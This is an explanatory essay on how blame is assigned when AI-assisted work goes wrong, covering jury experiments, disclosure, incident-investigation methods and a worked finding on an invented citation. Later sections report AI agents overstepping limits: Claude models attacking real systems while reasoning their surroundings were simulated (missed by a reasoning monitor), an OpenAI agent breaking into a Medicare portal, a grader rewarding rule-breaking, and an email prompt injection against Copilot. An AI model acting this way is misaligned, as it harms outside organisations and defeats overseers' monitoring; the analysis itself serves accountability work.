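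According to Carro and Lagnado's summary, participants in a 321-person study of everyday decisions also assigned more of the responsibility to the AI (Brailsford, Vetere and Velloso, 2025, *Responsibility Attribution in Human Interactions with Everyday AI Systems*). Results differ between technologies. *The Double Standard of Ownership* notes that people generally blame artificial agents less than humans, but often blame self-driving cars more than human drivers for similar accidents.

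The form of the question may also contribute. A single slider forces people to take blame from one party to give it to another, while separate scales let them blame everyone. *The Double Standard of Ownership* suggests that people might blame a party more if they judged it alone, because there would be no one else to blame.

*Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025) reports that describing an AI as the one acting, as in Google's claim that its model Gemini can "understand, explain and generate high-quality code", changes how much responsibility people assign to the AI and its makers. Readers may therefore judge the same facts differently if they read "the model fabricated a study" rather than "the draft contained a study that does not exist".

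### Doctors who overrule an AI

Mock-jury experiments test how people judge a professional who disagrees with an AI. In one with more than 1,300 members of the public, which Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes, a patient sued a radiologist for missing a brain bleed. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version:

| What participants learned about the AI | Share siding with the patient |
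|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and participants saw how often its all-clear results were wrong | About 33% |

Judging a radiologist more harshly for overruling a correct warning is partly fair, because a warning is a reason to look again. That reason is weaker the more often the AI raises false alarms. If nine in ten warnings are false, dismissing one is an ordinary part of the job.

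Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks people tend to assume that AI "gets everything perfect", and that telling them its error rate corrects this. Another possible explanation for the drop from 50% to 33% is that if the AI is rarely wrong when it gives the all-clear, its failure suggests that this bleed was unusually hard to see, which also makes the radiologist seem less at fault.

A follow-up experiment shows that the order of work affects blame. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a case in which a radiologist missed a bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. Some participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, while others read that the radiologist had looked both before and after. According to the preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the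 risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient when the radiologist had looked once, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when the radiologist had looked twice.

With samples of this size, the true difference could plausibly be from about 11 to 33 percentage points. The double reading added both an extra look and an opinion formed independently of the AI, so the experiment cannot show which one participants valued. They could also have drawn the opposite conclusion, since this radiologist missed the bleed twice. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether a double reading would help when the AI also misses the abnormality.

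Following an AI can protect a doctor even when the patient comes to harm. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, described a cancer patient harmed by a chemotherapy dose. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision:

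| Dose the patient received | AI's advice | US public | German public | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Doctor followed it | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Doctor rejected it | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Doctor followed it | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Doctor rejected it | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

American participants rated the same dose about 0.4 points more reasonable when the AI had recommended it. For the nonstandard dose, the difference was about 0.8 points among German physicians and almost nothing among the German public. The physicians' ratings matter because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The American results repeat those of Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. But the average rating was above the midpoint in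 every version, so many participants might have cleared the doctor regardless of the AI's recommendation.

These experiments suggest that agreeing with the AI is usually the safer choice for a professional who fears blame. Grayson Baird, who worked on the radiology studies, warns that this leads to unnecessary tests for patients. Office reviewers may face the same incentive, which would give them another reason to pass a model's draft unchanged. Real juries hear both sides and deliberate, as the jury in the Tesla case did, so these percentages don't predict verdicts.

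### Less credit for the same work

He, Houde and Weisz asked 155 knowledge workers at a large technology company to imagine writing a text with a partner, who was randomly assigned to be either "an AI system" or a colleague. Participants rated who deserved authorship on a scale from −3 (they were the sole author) through 0 (equal credit) to +3 (the partner was the sole author).

| Partner's contribution | AI | Colleague |
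|---|---|---|
| Corrects spelling and grammar | −2.74 | −2.15 |
| Elaborates on existing ideas | −1.17 | −0.69 |
| Writes about half the text | −0.67 | −0.16 |
| Writes the complete text when asked | 1.85 | 2.47 |
| Writes the complete text without being asked | 2.48 | 2.04 |

The AI received significantly less credit in 11 of 17 comparisons, by 0.3 to 0.65 points. The last row is an exception, and the difference there could be due to chance. An AI that wrote the whole text unprompted received significantly more credit than one that wrote it on request, but a human colleague's initiative made no significant difference. Similarly, the AI in the hacking stories received more blame once it made its own choices.

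On this scale, any credit taken from the AI goes to the person. Together with the loan experiments, this suggests that people often treat AI as a tool and give its user both the praise and the blame. The sample was unusual because almost a third of the participants developed, designed or studied generative AI for a living.

People who have used a model may be more self-serving. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, Ren (2026) had students solve problems, some with ChatGPT, and then explain why their answers were right or wrong. The students with ChatGPT tended to credit success to their own ability and effort, and to blame failure on the AI's advice or the difficulty of the task. The bias was modest, averaging 0.42 points on a scale from 1 to 7.

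Ren also asked a separate group three questions before each final answer, about their own reasons, the evidence behind ChatGPT's explanation, and what would make them reject it. In this group, the bias was 0.21, and students accepted 40% of ChatGPT's wrong recommendations instead of 62%. But ChatGPT was wrong in a third of the tasks, so blaming it for an error was sometimes accurate. The questions may have reduced the measured bias partly because students made fewer mistakes that they could blame on ChatGPT.

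### What it costs to disclose AI use

Early on, people commonly did not disclose their use of AI. In the 2024 "AI ghostwriter" study, Draxler and colleagues had people write postcards to a friend with help. According to He, Houde and Weisz's summary, participants were less likely to declare an AI's help than another person's, even though they did not think they had authored the AI's text. Yet in one of the experiments, 61.5% of participants thought declaring AI involvement should be mandatory.

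The credit ratings show how much credit workers can lose by admitting that an AI wrote the complete text at their request. On average, participants rated a worker in this position as deserving only an acknowledgement, not authorship. If the worker says nothing, everyone else still regards them as the sole author.

Disclosure can also invite suspicion. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers' Helping Behaviour* argues that when a person's work and an AI's are closely intertwined, coworkers may worry that the person is using AI to blur responsibility or shift blame, and may fear being drawn into this if they help. The Chinese journalists Ye describes fit this pattern, as they were reluctant to disclose their AI use for fear that colleagues would think them lazy.

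Records are misleading when people hide their use of AI. Suppose a city produces 100 reports and staff use AI for 60 of them but declare it for only 30. Suppose 5% of the AI-assisted reports and 1% of the others contain a false citation. The declared reports would have an error rate of 5%, and the 70 undeclared ones would have a rate of about 2.7%, because 30 of them also used AI. AI-assisted reports would appear to have less than twice the error rate of the others, when their actual rate is five times as high.

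If the people who hide their AI use also check its output least, the comparison could even reverse. Staff who disclose their use would look careful only because their colleagues were hiding worse work, and the city might then trust the tool too much. Punishing disclosure, even informally, therefore distorts the evidence the city needs to make the tool safer. Automatic records help because they do not rely on staff to report their AI use.

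### Precautions for whoever assigns the blame

Showing decision-makers the AI's error rates is the precaution with the best support, since it changed mock jurors' judgments. In the rent-subsidy case, the investigator should find out how often the model invents studies and, if the citation checker was on, how often the checker raised false alarms. Having reviewers record their own opinion before they see the AI's also changed judgments, at least when combined with a second look. Ren's questions have been tested as a precaution for people who use a model, but not for investigators. These experiments show that the precautions change people's judgments, but not that the new judgments are fairer.

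Judging conduct before learning the outcome is a sensible precaution because a bad result can make an ordinary decision look reckless. The city could give another experienced manager the report, the deadline and the day's workload, and ask what checks they would make, without revealing that a study was false. The experiments on loans, hacking and medical errors did not test whether knowing the outcome changes people's judgment, because every participant learned about the harm.

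An investigator can also swap the parties, as Carro and Lagnado did, and ask whether the analyst would deserve the same blame if a junior colleague had invented the study and the analyst had passed it on unchecked. A difference may be justified, for example if the analyst had been warned about the model but had no reason to distrust the colleague. If the investigator can't name a reason, the difference probably comes from bias. Nobody has tested whether this exercise makes judgments fairer, but it takes only a few minutes.

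Two investigators could also assess the case separately, one rating each party alone and the other dividing the blame among all of them. If the manager is judged much more harshly in one assessment, they should discuss why before deciding the manager's share. This is also untested, and it would not remove a bias both investigators share.

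## Reaching a finding after an incident

An investigation has to end with a document that sets out what happened, who is responsible and what will change. The same facts have to serve people who want different things. In the rent-subsidy case, the tenants want an explanation and their money back, while the analyst and the manager want to know whether they will keep their jobs.

### Five steps

Someone who did not write or approve the work, or buy the tool, should lead the investigation. They would then:

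1. **Preserve the evidence.** Stop automatic deletion, ask the vendor in writing to do the same, and save the exact version of the model if anyone still can. Take a statement from each person before they compare accounts. The city should correct the faulty report straight away, but keep the original.
2. **Build a timeline.** Put every event in one time zone, note which document each entry comes from, and leave the gaps visible. Continue past the error to show when each party learned of it and whom they told.
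3. **List the departures from reference conduct.** For each party, write down what it should have done and where that standard comes from, such as a staff rule or a contract. Then compare it with what the party did.
4. **Test each party.** Did it contribute to the harm? Did it know about the risk, or should it have known? Could it have prevented the harm? Did it have a duty to?
5. **Write two sets of findings.** One is meant to prevent a repeat, and the other to decide on sanctions.

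The four answers in step 4 have different consequences. A party that contributed to the harm and had a duty to prevent it owes an explanation. It is to blame only if it also both knew, or had good reason to find out, and had a realistic chance to act. A party that only had the power to prevent the harm may owe nothing for the past but still be the best one to fix the problem. For example, a vendor that could add a warning to its tool overnight should do so even if it did nothing wrong.

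### What follows from a finding against a model

The finding that the model invented the study may be true, but nobody can act on it unless it also names whoever can change the model or the way people use it. The model has no money to pay the tenants, and reprimanding it in the chat would not change what it writes for the next analyst. The developer can retrain the model, test it for invented sources and warn customers. The deployer can switch on a citation checker, restrict what the model may do, or stop using it. Each of these steps should become a duty with a deadline and a test of whether it worked.

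A finding can give the developer a duty to fix a problem without blaming the developer for it. But after the finding, both the developer and the deployer know about the problem. If the model invents another study a month after the city reported the first, neither can say it was unexpected.

### Three kinds of cause

*Incident analysis* is the field's name for working out why something went wrong. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) says its main goal is to prevent future incidents, and describes it as still nascent in AI safety. One of the more detailed methods comes from Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. They divide the causes of an incident into three kinds, which also fit a model that only drafts text:

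| Kind of cause | What it covers | Possible example in the rent-subsidy case |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, standing instructions, and the software that connects the model to users and tools | Training that rewarded confident answers over accurate ones |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the available information | A vague request and two city files that contained no suitable study |
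| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or act properly | Treating "make the case stronger" as a reason to supply a study |

Cognitive errors are closest to the harm, but they arise from the other two kinds. The term refers to flaws in the model's behavior and does not imply that the model has a human-like mind.

Sorting causes this way helps because different parties can fix different kinds of causes, but it often requires private information. In 2025 researchers found that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public record whether this was a failure of understanding, in which the model mistook the attacker's instructions for the user's, or a failure of decision-making, in which it recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. The two failures might need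 different fixes.

Investigators need three groups of information, and no single party holds all of it:

- **Activity logs** cover what went into and came out of the model and the software around it. The developer or deployer usually has these.
- **System documentation and access** include the model version, its settings, a log of recent changes and, in serious cases, access to the model itself. The developer has most of this.
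- **Tool information** covers what the model could do with a browser or a database, and what it did. Some of this, such as account permissions, may be known only to the user.

Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to include the less sensitive details by default, and they want developers and deployers to keep the rest for investigators who ask for it. At the time, Anthropic stored its customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Thirty days would be too short to investigate many errors that nobody notices at first. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer for uses where incidents are more likely or could be more severe. Those uses would probably include writing reports that affect people's housing.

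None of the framework's categories covers the person who reviewed the work, which is an important omission for joint outputs. Aviation's Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which Ezell and colleagues cite as a precedent, has separate levels for poor supervision and for the organisation's own practices. An investigator should add both. Otherwise, they could explain in detail why the model invented a study without mentioning that the manager had sixty documents to approve.

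### What aviation keeps apart

Under Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Courts and employers can still pursue the people involved, but in separate proceedings. In the United States, the parties to a lawsuit for damages may not use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of an accident, but they can use facts its investigators gathered.

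A pilot who expects punishment has a reason to say as little as possible. American pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The waiver doesn't apply if the violation involved a crime or an accident.

The same fact can mean different things in different proceedings. A safety investigator who learns that the manager spent six minutes on the report would ask why the city's process allowed only six minutes. A disciplinary hearing would ask whether the manager broke a rule and had a fair chance to follow it. A court hearing the tenants' claim would ask whether the city took reasonable care, and would need proof to a legal standard. A safety recommendation needs less proof. A one in three chance that a confusing approval screen contributed may be enough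 reason to redesign the screen, but it isn't enough to fire someone.

A city can copy the separation by keeping safety interviews out of disciplinary files, with exceptions for lies and deliberate harm. It usually can't copy the legal protection, so a court or someone making a public-records request could probably obtain the interviews. The city should tell staff this before interviewing them.

However, blame-free investigation can let a powerful organisation describe its own choices as "contributing factors" and never answer for them. The second set of findings is meant to prevent this, and it should cover managers, vendors and developers as well as whoever typed the prompt.

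### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Several AI companies published accounts of serious incidents in 2026. The incidents involved agents working alone rather than reports that a person edited, but people still chose the task, the safeguards and the monitoring, so the incidents are a fair test of the procedure.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. The tests were supposed to take place in a simulation. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported Anthropic's explanation that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

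The people involved acted unreasonably in several ways. In the prompts, they told the models that there was no internet access, which was false, and did not say which systems were off limits. The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours each, and no one stopped them. The earliest incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not identify it until August. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the partner's environment had been isolated as intended.

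That makes the configuration error a cause of all four, but it doesn't clear the models. In July, Anthropic had called the incidents closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation. It now attributed the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify carrying on, and to recklessness. It reached this view partly by re-running the models from points in the original transcripts with altered evidence:

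| Model | During the incident | In the re-runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Kept describing its surroundings as simulated despite strong evidence | Clearer signs of reality made little difference; it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise | Attacked much less often when given clues that nobody had authorised it |
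| Internal research model | Wrongly concluded that the internet was a replica, then stopped when it realised its mistake | Usually carried on attacking |

These results point to different remedies. A clear list of permitted targets would probably have helped with Opus 4.7, and the people who wrote the tests could have supplied one. A list would have been a much weaker safeguard for Mythos 5, so fixing that problem falls mostly to the people who train the model. The research model stopped during the real incident, but the re-runs suggest that this was partly luck, so its behavior is less reassuring than it looks from the log alone.

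Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access. A faulty connection cannot explain that case, so it is harder to treat the other Mythos 5 incident as purely a configuration problem.

Anthropic's change of mind is a good reason to label early findings as provisional. The company acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. The same reasoning also led one of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning, to judge that nothing real was at stake, so the monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident.

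Outsiders can check some of this because Anthropic released the Mythos 5 transcript. They cannot examine the training data, in which Anthropic found no single root cause, or repeat its search of about 481 million transcripts for further incidents. An independent search would be valuable because Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth incident. Anthropic has agreed to give METR, which evaluates AI models, wide access to transcripts and staff so that METR can conduct its own investigation. The initial agreement was for eight weeks and could be extended only if both sides agreed.

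The remedies also need checking. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. That is a large improvement, but a developer with a duty to stop the behaviour has not yet met that duty. Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation predicts what the models would do on the real internet.

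### When a model misbehaves and no harm follows

Anthropic's tests affected real organisations, but the procedure also has to work when a model does something wrong and nobody is hurt.

Suppose a company tests an agent on live websites, and the agent sends a false tip about a crime to a police force. The police's software marks the tip as spam. The company discovers this only weeks later and tells the police.

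An investigator should treat the delay as a separate failure. The agent sent the tip, while the company was responsible for giving it access to a live website and for not noticing what it did there. Better monitoring might not have prevented the tip, but it could have led to a phone call the same day, before a detective investigated it.

A spam label is also weak evidence of how dangerous the conduct was. The agent would have behaved the same way, and the company would have monitored it the same way, if the tip had named a real person and someone had believed it. Findings meant to prevent a repeat should therefore treat this tip as seriously as one that caused harm, though findings meant to sanction would normally take the lack of harm into account. If the company said that its agents had done no other harm, outsiders would largely have to trust it, because it would choose which actions to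 search for and hold most of the logs. The police could at least check their own records.

### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed much of what followed from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) supplies some later dates:

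| Date in eastern Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has documented the incident internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and notifies the national cyber agency | 88 |
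| 22 September | The agency first asks OpenAI for details | 95 |

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, dated the breach to 18 June, which is probably the date of the same event in an earlier time zone. Bot Mutiny reports an interval of 84 days, which matches a count from that date to the Australian date of the email, but the real interval was just under 83. The extra day hardly matters here, though it could matter a great deal if the law set a deadline for reporting.

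The table shows that OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident and at least another 29 to report it. The first delay points to weak monitoring, and the second to a decision about when to tell the victim. OpenAI says it wanted to finish investigating first and now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Services Australia checked the inbox only once a day and took 12 days to ask for details. Each of these delays left more time in which somebody else could have exploited the same weakness, though none of them caused the break-in.

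The two sides also described the event differently. OpenAI's email was about a "security vulnerability", which directs attention to the agency's server. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the prime minister's office wrote of "a rogue AI agent" that had "infiltrated government websites". Both descriptions leave out the people at OpenAI. A better finding would start with the fact that OpenAI ran an agent without the safeguards of its public models, gave it internet access, and did not notice for weeks that it had broken into a government system.

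Under the four tests, OpenAI contributed to the breach, could have prevented it and had a duty to. It is less certain what the company knew in June. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had seen early signs of agents using the internet in unintended ways before one broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. If those signs came before 19 June, OpenAI deserves considerably more blame than if they came afterwards. Services Australia also contributed by running a portal with a weakness, but the public record does not show whether it knew about the weakness.

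OpenAI told the agency that its review had found no evidence of access to patient-level records or personal information. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quoted the prime minister as saying that no personal information "is believed to have been accessed at this stage". These statements agree, but outsiders cannot tell how much the prime minister relied on OpenAI's account. The government released 18 recommendations from its review of the incident but kept the findings private. The public can therefore see what the government plans to change, but not the evidence for those changes or whether any official fell short.

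OpenAI apologised and announced an Australian task force, as The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reported. The government may also turn the duty to control a model into law. The review recommended considering mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents, and options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Australia already has such an offence for foreign bribery, under which a company can be guilty when someone working for it pays a bribe, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent this. With an AI version, prosecutors could be spared having to prove that anyone at the company intended the break-in, and a model's misconduct would lead directly to questions about the company's precautions.

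*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Medicare incident was one of 19 that OpenAI had disclosed by mid-October. In another, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. An automated grader, which scores a model's work, marked some of the model's responses as correct. If training rewards such responses, the model may become more likely to break rules again. Ezell and colleagues would call this a system factor, and only the developer could correct it.

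Sometimes investigators cannot establish whose agent was involved. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that the research lab Transluce found agents misusing several government sites, and that some of this activity was "not clearly attributable to OpenAI". A finding in such a case should record the developer as unknown, even if it seems obvious which company it was.

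### A model finding for the rent-subsidy report

Suppose the city's full log survives. The vendor supplied the writing tool with its citation checker off, and the city never switched it on. A staff notice had told employees to look up every source in an AI draft. The manager had sixty documents to approve that day and had complained about the workload a month earlier. The same version of the model is still available for testing.

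In the finding below, a point is "established" if a record shows it directly, "probable" if it is the best explanation but others remain possible, and "undetermined" if the evidence does not settle it.

**Finding on the false study in the rent-subsidy report**

The model cited a nonexistent study in two of its four drafts. The analyst chose one of those two and left the citation in. The manager approved the report in six minutes, and the council then cut the programme.

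| Party | Finding | Evidence | Confidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | Left the checker off and gave the manager too little time | Tool settings, approval queue, the manager's complaint | Established | Switch on the checker and limit daily approvals within two weeks |
| Analyst | Did not look up the study or tell the manager that a model had drafted the report | Edit log, staff notice, the PDF | Established | List the sources checked in every future report |
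| Manager | Did not look up the study, but had little chance to | Viewing log, approval queue | Probable | Send back any report that arrives without that list |
| Vendor | Supplied the tool with the checker off | Contract, default settings | Established | Turn the checker on by default and tell other customers |
| Developer | Its model invents sources, and does so more often when asked for a stronger case | 30 of 200 test runs with the analyst's wording, 6 of 200 with neutral wording | Established for this version | Reduce the rate, publish it and repeat the test within three months |
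| Council | May have cut the programme because of the study | Minutes, which give no reasons for the votes | Undetermined | Vote again on a corrected report and restore the subsidies until then |

The test runs support an estimate of how often this model invents a source, but they do not show how to weigh the analyst's carelessness against the city's workload. This finding therefore gives no percentages of blame.

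The city will write to every affected tenant, say that the report cited a study that does not exist, and name an official who will answer questions.

A separate hearing on sanctions will consider the analyst's conduct, using the log and the staff notice but not the safety interviews. It should take into account that the analyst admitted the error when first asked. The evidence does not justify disciplining the manager. The official who received the manager's complaint and did not act on it should explain why at the same hearing.
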